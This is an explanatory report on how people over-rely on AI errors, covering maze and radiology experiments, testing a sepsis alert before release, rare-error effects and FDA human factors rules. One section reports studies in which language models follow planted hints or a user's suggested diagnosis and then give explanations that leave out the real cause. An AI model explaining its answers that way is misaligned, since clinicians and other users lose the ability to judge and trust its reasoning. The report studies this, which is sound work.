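Explanations can help people catch errors. The clearest demonstration is *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, by Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), which reports five experiments with 731 people in total. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

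The highlighted route made no clear difference to over-reliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in the largest, a grid of 50 by 50 squares. Following a highlighted line to see whether it crosses a wall takes much less effort than solving a maze of that size alone. When Vasconcelos and colleagues instead wrote the route out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as when they had no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after crossing a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, although only 15 people saw it.

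Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people often choose to over-rely on an AI after weighing the effort of checking its output against what they stand to gain. In one experiment they paid either 1 cent or 50 cents for each correctly solved maze, and participants over-relied less when offered 50 cents. Someone who expects the AI to be wrong one time in five gains at most 10 cents on average by checking a 50-cent maze, and a fifth of a cent by checking a 1-cent maze. If she doesn't think that gain is worth the effort, she will accept the suggestion unchecked.

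The same reasoning may also explain why people check accurate systems less. If the X-ray program is wrong once in 1,000 images and a proper check takes 30 seconds, a doctor needs more than eight hours of checking to catch one error. A hospital might think that worthwhile if the error is a missed collapsed lung, but a doctor with many patients waiting may not.

Most of the findings fit the account that an explanation helps people catch errors when checking it is easier than doing the task without it, and when the explanation visibly shows that a wrong output is wrong. The highlighted route in a large maze met both conditions. The heatmaps in the *JAMA* study met only the second, because they revealed the fault but clinicians still had to read the X-ray themselves to find the right diagnosis. The arguments about students' results met neither, because even careful reading would not have revealed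 the student's grade.

A task's difficulty alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation will help. Even a hard maze is easy to check once someone has drawn the route, but a hard diagnosis may stay hard to check after a program has listed its reasons. A doctor who is unsure of the diagnosis also has less knowledge to judge those reasons with.

More recent experiments fit this account, though they don't repeat the maze study exactly. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), Warren, Shklovski and colleagues asked 208 people to decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open two documents containing the evidence behind the verdict. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, another an explanation of the system's uncertainty, and a third no real explanation.

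People used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the incorrect ones, and the type of explanation made no significant difference. They named the evidence most often as a basis for their decisions. Almost two-thirds opened both documents for every claim. In earlier studies that offered links to outside sources, people clicked on them only 10–28% of the time. One likely reason is that Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, so looking at them took a single click.

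Explanations seem to have replaced some of this checking. In the group without a real explanation, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the other two groups. Less checking did no measurable harm here, but it could when an explanation misrepresents its source. Because every group had the evidence, the experiment can't show how much the evidence itself reduced over-reliance. Participants also lost nothing by rejecting a verdict, whereas a doctor who orders more tests uses up time and may delay treatment.

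Making checking as easy as possible may not always be best. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments, in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 corrected mistakes in short texts. Partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the user, reduced over-reliance on incorrect suggestions, possibly because people couldn't just read a complete solution and agree with it.

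The difficult case for the X-ray program is "no collapse found", because a heatmap can't highlight a collapse the program has missed. The program could instead draw a line where it has placed the edge of the lung. If the line ran along the ribs while the lung in the image had shrunk away from them, a doctor could see the mismatch at a glance, much as people saw a route crossing a wall. Only a test with doctors could show whether they would notice it during a night shift.

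### Stated reasons and actual causes

An LLM can write out its reasoning before it answers (a chain of thought) or explain its answer afterwards. In both cases, the text may not describe what produced the answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers commonly plant a hint in a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but the explanation doesn't mention it, the explanation has left out a cause.

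*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) added hints such as "The correct answer is option B" to 100 medical exam questions. When the hint was wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus chose the suggested answer 80% of the time, ChatGPT-5 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%, although all three had scored at least 86% without hints. Claude's explanations mentioned the wrong hint about half the time, and the other two models' explanations almost never did.

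Afolabi and colleagues also removed pieces of information from the questions, one at a time, to see whether the steps in the models' stated reasoning mattered. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The other 90% of the steps weren't necessarily false, because a medical question often contains several clues to the same diagnosis, and a model that used all of them could still answer correctly after losing one.

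Reasoning models vary widely in how often they mention a hint that changed their answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. The rates also depend on how the explanations are scored. In related work by Young, three automatic methods for classifying the same explanations gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

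Where the hint appears matters more to users. Young searched for keywords and found mentions of hints in about 87.5% of the models' preliminary reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. He suggests that models suppress the information, but the answers may simply be shorter and leave out more of everything. Either way, someone who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary of the reasoning rather than the original, according to Palod and colleagues.

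Asking a model to explain its answer afterwards may not reveal what caused it. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted sentences into the reasoning of three models and found that this reliably changed their answers. They then asked the models to explain the change. For the most extreme insertions, the models left out the inserted text and gave unrelated reasons in over 90% of their explanations. So a chain of thought can influence an answer even when the model's later explanation of that answer is false.

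These percentages come from questions with planted hints, which ordinary questions don't contain, so they aren't general rates of false explanations. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) finds that the role of stated reasoning changes with task difficulty. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of a model's answers in more natural conversations by editing the user's request and measuring how the answers change.

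In one of their examples, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of numbers a piece of code would produce in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed two parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only one of 30. The misleading names had caused the error, but a reader would be unlikely to guess that from a confident description of the code. Karvonen and colleagues also found unfaithful reasoning in cases without planted hints. Three tools for reading a model's internal activity did not help another AI predict which edits would change an answer, so developers can't yet count on such tools to reveal the causes that an explanation leaves out.

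Checking whether a model answers consistently, or whether several models agree, can also miss the problem. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), which covers 150 medical exam questions, reports that answers can match across runs or models while the stated reasoning differs or merely justifies an answer already chosen.

These studies measure only models, so they don't show how many wrong answers people accept because an explanation is unfaithful. An unfaithful explanation can also help someone catch an error. The AI in the maze experiments was simulated, so the highlighted route described no real computation, but people could still use it to check whether the suggested exit worked. Similarly, a doctor can check a drug calculation line by line without knowing how the model arrived at it. Nor is a faithful explanation always enough for people to catch an error. The heatmaps in the *JAMA* study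 pointed to what the biased model was using, and clinicians still followed the model.

Faithfulness matters more when a doctor treats the AI's answer as independent evidence. Suppose she types that she suspects pneumonia, and the model agrees because she suggested it but cites the patient's fever and cough. Both reasons are true and relevant, so checking them won't reveal that the model repeated her own opinion, and she would believe she had a second one. In Young's tests, when a hint exploited a model's tendency to agree with people and changed its answer, the hint appeared in the reasoning only 53.9% of the time.

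## Measuring users' responses to errors before release

How people respond to AI errors varies with the users, the task and the display, so the makers of a new system have to measure it themselves. The fourth premise of the argument is that they can do this well enough before release. The main method is error injection, which Qazi and colleagues used with doctors and Kaufman and colleagues used with people watching a simulated car. A maker has a narrower job than those researchers because it only needs to know about its own system's errors, users and screens.

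### Planning a test for a sepsis alert

Sepsis is an emergency in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. A hospital might use a program that regularly checks every ward patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and blood tests. When the program calculates a high risk of sepsis, it sends an alert to the nurse's phone and lists the measurements that contributed most. The nurse decides whether to call a doctor, and the doctor decides whether to start antibiotics.

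The makers begin by listing the errors the program can make and the decision that each one affects. These invented figures are for a hospital with 300 sepsis patients a year:

| Error | Decision it affects | Possible harm | Cases a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert for a patient with sepsis | Whether the nurse calls a doctor | Late treatment, possibly death | 60 |
| Alert for a patient without sepsis | Whether the doctor gives antibiotics | Side effects, wasted time | 2,000 |
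| Correct alert with wrong reasons | Where the doctor looks for the infection | Wrong antibiotic | 90 |
| Correct alert that arrives late | How urgently the nurse acts | Late treatment | 30 |

The test should include cases of missed sepsis because they can be fatal. A single false alarm does little harm, but a nurse who has answered several may ignore the next alert, even if it is correct. The test therefore needs enough false alarms to show how they affect nurses' responses to correct alerts. It can leave out errors that are both rare and mild.

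A list of wrong outputs leaves out other risks. TU Dresden's *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* summarises the seven risks in Mathias and colleagues' 2026 *NEJM AI* guide to the human side of medical AI: misread outputs, too much or too little trust, automation bias, loss of skill, stress caused by the technology, use beyond the intended purpose, and errors connected with system changes or operating modes. For example, nurses might start using the sepsis alert on children, although its makers developed it for adults. Or a nurse might not notice that the program has paused for maintenance and take the lack of alerts as a sign that no patient has sepsis. The makers can stage both situations in a short test, but not a gradual loss of skill.

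The guide also recommends defining who will use the system, in what setting, and how tasks are divided between people and the system. Without that definition, the makers can't tell whether a nurse who waits for an alert before checking a patient has made a mistake or used the system as intended.

The participants should resemble the people who will use the alert, including new staff and people who work nights, because testing only senior staff would make the effect of errors look smaller than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms (breast X-rays) with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced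 ones.

Each participant then works through a simulated shift, with patients whose records change over time. Some participants have no alert, some have the alert alone, and some have the alert with its reasons. Most outputs are correct, a few are wrong, and a few correct alerts come with wrong reasons. Each patient should appear with a correct output for some participants and a wrong one for others. Otherwise the wrong outputs might fall on the hardest patients, and the makers would blame the AI's errors for mistakes that participants made because the cases were hard.

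The group without the alert shows how many mistakes staff would make anyway. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, researchers made an AI wrongly label four abnormal chest X-rays as normal. Radiologists missed 2.7% of these cases without AI and between 20.7% and 33.0% with it, depending on the set-up. The estimates are rough because there were only four such cases, but the comparison clearly shows that the AI caused most of the misses.

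Most researchers get a similar comparison by asking each person to decide before and after seeing the advice, as in 20 of the 22 studies covered by *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. This method suits the sepsis alert less well, because on a real ward the alert may arrive before the nurse has formed a view. The physicians in Xu's skin study deferred to the AI more when its suggestion came first, so a test that asked nurses to decide before seeing the alert would probably underestimate how many errors they accept.

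Participants should also know that the alert comes from an AI. Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 teachers were less likely to correct an unfairly harsh grade if they believed an AI had given it. Gaube and colleagues found no such effect among doctors reading X-rays. Since the effect seems to vary, it is safest to test with the label that the product will carry.

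### Recording what people do

For false alarms, the error acceptance rate is the share in which the doctor treats the patient for sepsis. For missed cases, it is the share in which nobody calls a doctor within a set time, such as an hour. The makers also count the correct alerts that staff dismiss and record whether each patient with sepsis received the right treatment in time.

The time people take to notice a case the system missed is easy to misreport. Suppose 20 nurses have the alert, which stays silent while a patient gets worse. Twelve notice after 15 minutes on average, and eight still haven't noticed when the session ends. Of 20 nurses without the alert, 18 notice after 20 minutes on average. Comparing only those averages makes the nurses with the alert look faster, although four times as many of them failed to notice during the session. The makers need to report how many nurses noticed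 as well as how long they took.

A trust questionnaire would be much cheaper than a simulated shift, but *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* concludes that ratings don't necessarily reveal whether people rely on a system appropriately. Most of the studies it reviews collected ratings of trust, confidence or usefulness alongside behaviour. Someone may trust a system highly just because it tends to agree with them, and wrong advice misled the radiologists studied by Gaube and colleagues even though they rated AI advice low.

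A rating also describes the system as a whole, while the danger arises in particular cases. Two nurses might both give the sepsis alert seven out of ten for trust, even though one dismisses most of its false alarms and acts on its correct alerts, while the other acts on any alert that arrives when she isn't busy. The makers can't tell from these ratings which nurse uses the system safely. Questionnaires are more useful for finding out why people behaved as they did, for example because they misread a symbol on the screen.

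Some measures of behaviour also don't account for whether the AI was right. Eight of the 22 studies recorded how often people agreed with the AI, and eight recorded how often they switched to its answer. Ten studies used a more informative measure, relative AI reliance, which is the share of cases in which people who were wrong at first switched to correct advice. Its counterpart, relative self-reliance, is the share in which people who were right at first rejected wrong advice.

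Researchers therefore have workable measures of reliance, but they have rarely applied them to professionals doing their own jobs. Twenty of the 22 studies tested novices, and about a third simulated the AI.

### What a small test can rule out

Suppose 15 nurses each encounter one missed case of sepsis, and all 15 catch it. It would be wrong to conclude that nurses never accept this error. If a share p of all nurses would accept it, the chance that none of n nurses does so is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper 95% bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

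Upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 15 nurses, the bound is 18%. In other words, even if nearly one nurse in five would accept the error, a test of this size would still have a 5% chance of finding nobody who did. The bound shrinks slowly as the test grows:

| Independent users, none of whom accepts the error | Upper 95% bound on the acceptance rate |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
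| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Whether a bound of 18% is good enough depends on how often the error occurs. The hypothetical hospital has 60 missed cases a year, so an acceptance rate of 18% would leave about 11 patients without timely treatment each year, while a rate of 1% would leave fewer than one.

The estimate is just as imprecise if some nurses accept the error. If three of 15 do, the observed rate is 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%.

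The formula assumes that answers are independent, so the makers can't show 20 errors to each of 15 nurses and count 300 exposures, even though recruiting 299 nurses is difficult. Answers from the same nurse tend to resemble each other, because nurses vary from checking almost nothing to checking everything. A nurse who has caught one planted error may also start looking for more.

A standard correction divides the number of answers by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per person and ρ measures how similar one person's answers are, from 0 (no more similar than answers from different people) to 1 (identical). If ρ is 0.3, the 300 answers carry about as much information as 45 independent ones. If nobody accepted an error, the upper bound on the rate of accepting errors would then be roughly 6% instead of 1%.

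*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports 360 readings from only nine readers, who each looked for aneurysms (bulging arteries) in 20 brain scans, with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly flagged an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan as unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. But each group's 30 readings came from only three people, so one unusually suggestible or stubborn reader could account for much of the difference between the groups.

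The makers can use a mixed model, a statistical method that gives each person their own baseline, to handle repeated answers from the same person. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) used one in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* to analyse 5,013 bowel examinations by 13 doctors. Before AI was introduced, the share of examinations in which the experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres ranged from 11.6% to 37.3%, depending on the doctor. Treating such different doctors as interchangeable would have made the results look far more certain than they were.

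### Errors that are rare in use

If a program makes an error once in 500 patients, a nurse would have to assess about 500 simulated patients to encounter one error. To save time, researchers make errors much more common in experiments than they are in practice. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the AI was right in the first 10 cases and wrong in 12 of the next 40.

People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, a pattern psychologists call the prevalence effect. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes the laboratory experiment that established it. People searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

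Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found a gap of similar size among specialists at work. Over nine months, they slipped 100 old mammograms with invented names, half of which showed cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. The additions were so few that only about 1% of all the scans the radiologists read contained a cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the added mammograms. Six of them later read the same 100 mammograms in a laboratory and missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed at work.

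Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. But a lack of motivation is an unlikely explanation, because the radiologists had more reason to be careful in the clinic, where they believed they were reading real patients' scans.

Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) found in *Taking prevalence effects on the road* that people often miss rare hazards in road scenes too, so the effect isn't limited to X-rays. In a NASA experiment, *Level of Automation and Failure Frequency Effects on Simulated Lunar Lander Performance*, Marquez and Ramirez found that pilots who met failures in 75% of simulated Moon landings diagnosed them better than those who met failures in 25%. This is weaker evidence because the experiment had only ten pilots.

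Having more people judge each case may not reduce errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion. Majority votes among seven students missed even more. A vote corrects individual mistakes only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, and here the students shared a bias towards answering "healthy".

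These experiments concern rare targets, which differ somewhat from rare AI errors. More direct evidence comes from *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), in which 577 people used an AI that made errors on 10%, 30% or 50% of diagram-drawing tasks. People who saw more errors used the AI less. A test with far more errors than the real product may therefore make participants more suspicious of the AI than real users would be.

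Both lines of evidence suggest that tests tend to underestimate how many errors people will accept in use. Neither provides a correction factor. In the mammography study, the miss rate was two and a half times as high in the clinic as in the laboratory, but nobody knows whether that ratio would hold for nurses using a sepsis alert.

### Testing people during real work

Airports already inject errors during real work through their Threat Image Projection system, which many countries require. It adds pictures of weapons to the X-ray images of passengers' bags and tells screeners immediately when they spot a fake. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether this kind of practice also helps people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. They found more of these Ts when the researchers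 mixed in extra displays that always contained a T and pointed it out afterwards.

The benefit depended on how closely the planted targets matched the real ones, so practice with one kind of sepsis might do little to help a nurse notice another. Planted cases also aren't always better than the existing safeguard. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that adding planted cases to breast screening didn't improve detection over having two people check every scan.

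Planted cases are ethical in airports and radiology departments because the weapons and patients aren't real. They wouldn't work at the bedside, because a nurse would notice that there was no patient. Silencing the sepsis alert for a real patient to see who notices would put that patient's life at risk. On public roads, an intentional mistake by a car would endanger everyone nearby. The makers of these systems have to rely on simulators and closed tracks instead.

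People in a simulator know they are being watched, and they usually have to consent beforehand. Telling them that the AI may be wrong can change the result. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 93% of participants who were warned said they had noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who were not. The radiologists in the hidden-mammogram study had also consented, but the test cases arrived one at a time over months, and no radiologist reported recognising one. A maker could similarly tell nurses that some sessions over the coming months will contain planted errors, without saying which.

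Participants also have little to do except the test. A nurse on a ward has several patients, and checking a silent alert for one takes time from the others. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant costs more as an AI's errors become rarer, and that employers should explicitly reward vigilance. A realistic test would include interruptions and competing tasks, and would pay participants extra for each error they catch only if the hospital intends to do the same for its staff.

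### Habits and skills that change over months

A nurse may respond to the alert differently on her hundredth day than on her first. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* notes that most studies measure reliance one decision at a time and that few track how it changes over time. People may also lose the skills they need to catch the program's errors, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators.

The evidence that medical AI erodes doctors' skills is mixed, and most of it comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera while software highlights possible polyps. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who had become used to the software. When they worked without it, they found adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, in 22.4% of examinations, down from 28.4% before the software was introduced. The study was observational, so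 differences between the earlier and later patients might explain part of the drop.

Pedersen and colleagues followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they had polyp-detection software, while they used it, and after researchers removed it. Inexperienced doctors found sizeable polyps in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. Experienced doctors' rates barely changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found no clear gain or loss of skill in either group.

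This doesn't rule out a loss. For experienced doctors, the confidence interval allows for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. *Reply to Henry and East*, by researchers who also found no loss of skill in their colonoscopy study, describes the recent studies as too varied for a definitive conclusion.

A one-day test can't show whether nurses will get worse at recognising sepsis after they start relying on a new alert. Before release, the makers can at least measure how well staff recognise sepsis without the alert. Without that baseline, the hospital won't be able to tell later whether its nurses have lost the skill.

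### Whether a trial of patient outcomes is enough

One might argue that, because users' responses to errors are so hard to measure, developers could skip that step and compare patient outcomes with and without the system. Such a trial has real users, real workloads and errors at their natural frequency, so its results reflect the errors users accept, the good advice they reject and any loss of attention.

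The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening shows how well this can work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for over 105,000 women randomly assigned to standard screening or screening with AI. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, the software sent low-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial's main measure was interval cancers, cancers that screening didn't detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

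There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it, a ratio of 0.88 (confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance that an increase of up to 20% would count as "non-inferior". AI narrowly met that standard, because the upper end of the interval was an 18% increase. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

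ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) overstates the result when it says AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, since the difference between 82 and 93 cases could easily be chance. The finding that AI-supported screening was not much worse is solid, though, and an earlier analysis found that it cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

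None of this required measuring how often radiologists accept the AI's mistakes. For a stable system in a stable setting, a good outcome trial measures average safety better than error injection can. Such a trial is therefore a counterexample to the literal claim that nobody can deploy an AI system safely without knowing how its errors affect users.

An average can hide a rare failure. For example, a fault might make the software label every scan from a damaged detector as low-risk. Even if the fault affected none of the 53,043 women in the AI group, the formula for small samples would give an upper bound on its rate of about one woman in 17,700. In a programme that screens a million women a year, that could mean up to about 56 cases. The makers could plant such a fault in a test to find out whether radiologists would notice it.

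Averages can also hide harm to small groups. Suppose that without AI there are 100 interval cancers a year, five of them in women with an unusual type of breast tissue. If AI reduces the other 95 to 80 but doubles the five to ten, the total falls to 90 and the trial looks successful. MASAI found similar benefits across ages and levels of breast density, except for cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue. ecancer reports that the researchers collected no information on race or ethnicity.

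The results also may not carry over to other hospitals. The trial took place in one country with one type of mammography machine, and its radiologists were moderately to highly experienced. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions hurt the performance of inexperienced readers far more. A hospital with many junior radiologists would need to know whether the Swedish result depended on experienced readers catching the AI's errors.

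By the time an outcome trial ends, hospitals may also be buying a later version of the software with different errors. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) identifies the program as version 1.7.0 of Transpara. The women had their scans in 2021 and 2022, and the full results appeared in January 2026. An update can make a team perform worse even if it makes the software more accurate.

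An outcome trial also exposes patients to the system before anyone knows the result. The MASAI researchers limited the danger by having at least one radiologist read every scan, but that safeguard works only if radiologists catch the AI's errors. A maker that hasn't tested whether they do has little evidence that its trial is safe to start.

### What a maker can learn before release

Small tests are good at finding errors that many people accept. If 30% of nurses would accept a missed case of sepsis, and 15 nurses each encounter one in a test, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one will accept it. If 10% would accept it, the chance is still 79%, but at 1% it is only 14%. The makers can expect to find the errors that users accept most often and see how this happens, but a test this small can't show that users almost never accept an error.

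Evaluators can also compare designs. To detect whether a new display reduces the share of AI errors that nurses accept from 40% to 20%, they would need about 80 nurses per display, each shown one error. The comparison may be more trustworthy than either rate alone, because both groups work under the same artificial conditions. It could still mislead if one display works mainly by attracting attention and nurses stop noticing it after a month.

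The decision determines how precise the estimate must be. Suppose staff at the hypothetical hospital currently recognise sepsis too late in 45 of 300 patients a year. The new alert misses 60 of the 300, and staff act in time whenever it sounds. If staff accept the alert's silence in all 60 cases, 60 patients are treated late, 15 more than now. The alert breaks even at an error acceptance rate of 75%, when 45 of the 60 are treated late.

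In a test, 22 of 40 nurses (55%) trust the system when it gives no alert. The confidence interval runs from about 38% to 71%, just below the break-even point. This result shouldn't reassure the makers, because missed cases are rarer on a real ward than in the test, and the true rate could well exceed 75%. They would need a better alert, or a display that reminds nurses to keep checking.

If an improved alert missed only 30 patients, the hospital would have fewer late treatments than before, even if nurses accepted the alert's silence every time. The makers would no longer need to know precisely how often nurses accept that silence when a case is missed, provided that staff still acted on correct alerts. They could use the remaining test sessions to find out how many false alarms it takes before nurses stop acting on correct alerts.

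## What medical device rules and the EU AI Act require

Regulators have some say in what the makers of an X-ray program or a sepsis alert test before release. In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a medical device, and the FDA reviews many devices before they go on sale. In the European Union, the AI Act adds rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Both sets of rules include provisions about users, but neither requires companies to measure how often users accept the AI's errors.

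### Four questions and three categories

The FDA published its final guidance on human factors information on 29 May 2026 and has applied it since 1 August. The guidance covers what makers should submit about how people use a device when they ask for permission to sell it. It isn't binding, and makers may take another approach that satisfies the law.

The maker starts with what the FDA calls a use-related risk analysis, a table of users' tasks, the mistakes they could make and the harm that could result. The maker also records how the design reduces each risk and how they will check that it does. A task is critical if doing it wrongly, or not doing it at all, could seriously harm the patient or user.

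For the hypothetical X-ray program, one task would be interpreting the message "no collapse found". A doctor could mistake it for proof that the patient is well and leave a collapsed lung untreated, so the task is critical. The makers might add a reminder that the program misses small collapses, then test the reminder in a simulated shift. They can easily list over-reliance in the FDA's table, but they have to think of including it.

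The maker then works through four questions, which the FDA calls decision points:

| Decision point | Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Is this a change to an existing device, or a new device with an interface like one the maker already sells? | Go to B | Go to C |
| B | Does the change affect the interface, users, uses, setting, training or labelling? | Go to C | Category 1 |
| C | Does a new device have critical tasks, or does a change add or affect any? | Go to D | Category 2 |
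| D | Given the interface's history, its complexity and the existing safeguards, should the maker submit test results? | Category 3 | Category 2 |

In category 1, the maker submits a conclusion and a short summary. In category 2, it adds a description of the users, their training, the setting and the interface, a list of known problems, and its reasons for leaving out test results. In category 3, it submits a full report, including the risk analysis and the results of human factors validation.

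FDA staff gave several examples at a public briefing in July, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (2026). Enlarging the reservoir of an implanted drug pump changes the labelling but no critical task, so it falls in category 2. Replacing the pump programmer's monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen falls in category 3, because doctors use it for critical tasks, the interface is complex, and such devices have a history of mistakes. A new blood lancet, a blade for pricking the skin, also involves critical tasks, but it is simple and familiar enough for category 2.

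Decision Point D is new and leaves the most room for judgement. Lenz (2026) explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information* that in the 2022 draft, a yes at Decision Point C led straight to category 3. Lenz, who advises device companies, warns them to have their test results ready anyway, because in her experience FDA reviewers expect to see them.

The X-ray program would reach D because it is a new device with a critical task. Its makers could then argue that a single line of text is about as simple as an interface can be. But simple advice can still mislead, and Gaube and colleagues found that a few written sentences about an X-ray can mislead doctors. A display that is easy to read may also be easy to accept without checking. The FDA allows for this objection, since its staff described D as a judgement on all the evidence, including the clinical impact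 of using the device. They also said that features such as AI keep changing what "complex" means.

### What a maker must do

The category determines only what a maker submits. At the briefing, Andrea Fiala of the FDA's human factors team confirmed that a category 1 device must meet the same standard of validation testing as a similar category 3 device.

The duty to do human factors work comes from the binding Quality Management System Regulation, which requires makers of certain devices to verify and validate their designs. The regulation incorporates ISO 13485, an international standard under which a design must meet usability requirements. But Fiala added that the FDA does not automatically require human factors processes for any specific device, or exempt any device from them. Makers follow their own procedures to decide when to run human factors validation.

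A hospital that installs a category 1 update therefore can't tell from the category whether anyone tested the update with users. The maker may have done a thorough study, or it may have decided that none was necessary. The FDA recommends that makers keep human factors records even when they don't submit them, and Lenz thinks inspectors may now look at these records more closely. An inspection could reveal that there was no study, but perhaps only after doctors have been using the update for months.

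### The improved lesion detector

One of the FDA's examples concerns software that marks possible growths on the video during an examination of the digestive tract, as polyp detectors do in colonoscopy. The maker improves the algorithm's ability to detect lesions but leaves the interface unchanged. This is a change to an existing device, so the answer at A is yes. The answer at B is no, which puts the update in category 1. The FDA's sample text for such a submission is two short paragraphs concluding that no further human factors test data is needed.

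The weakness is that the list at B doesn't include the errors users encounter, so the maker stops there and never reaches the question about critical tasks. Yet Bansal and colleagues found that an update can make an AI system more accurate but its users less accurate when it introduces unfamiliar errors. For example, a doctor may have learned that her software misses flat growths and look for those herself. If the new version finds flat growths but misses some at the edge of the picture, nothing on the screen will warn her. False alarms could also increase until she starts ignoring the software's marks, even though each one looks the same as before.

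There is a good case for the FDA's approach because the human factors category is only one part of the review. A binding rule for this type of device (Federal Register, 2023) requires clinical performance testing under expected conditions of use, tests of the algorithm alone, and a usability assessment showing that intended users can operate the device safely and correctly. If doctors use the updated software in the clinical test, their responses to its new errors will affect the results.

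Repeating the usability test might also reveal little. Doctors who could see and understand the marks before the update can still do so afterwards, and a test with 15 doctors would probably miss a subtle change in how they respond to errors. Patients would also wait longer for software that finds more growths. The software adds marks to a picture that the doctor is already searching, so she has a chance to find growths it misses.

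These points are strongest if the maker tests the new version clinically with doctors and includes cases that the old version got right, and weaker if it relies on the algorithm's own scores. The Federal Register rule lists wrong results "due to user overreliance on the device" as a separate risk, but the measures it lists for that risk are labelling and usability assessment. It includes clinical testing only as a measure against algorithm failure. The labelling must warn against over-reliance, but a doctor may have read that warning once, years before the update.

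The same rule complicates the FDA's example, because the labelling must summarise the clinical testing and the algorithm's own performance. If the maker tests the improved algorithm and publishes the new figures, the labelling changes. The answer at B then seems to be yes, and the maker must consider whether the update affects a critical task. An update could therefore move up a category because its maker reported the improvement, which has little to do with the danger to patients. The FDA's example avoids this by assuming that the labelling stays the same.

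Category 1 is reasonable for most improvements of this kind, but the maker should first have to check whether the update changes the errors that doctors see. It could do this without recruiting anyone, by running both versions on the same recordings and counting the growths that only the old version found. If there were hardly any, and false alarms had not increased, a short summary would be enough. If there were many, the maker would have reason to go on to the question about critical tasks.

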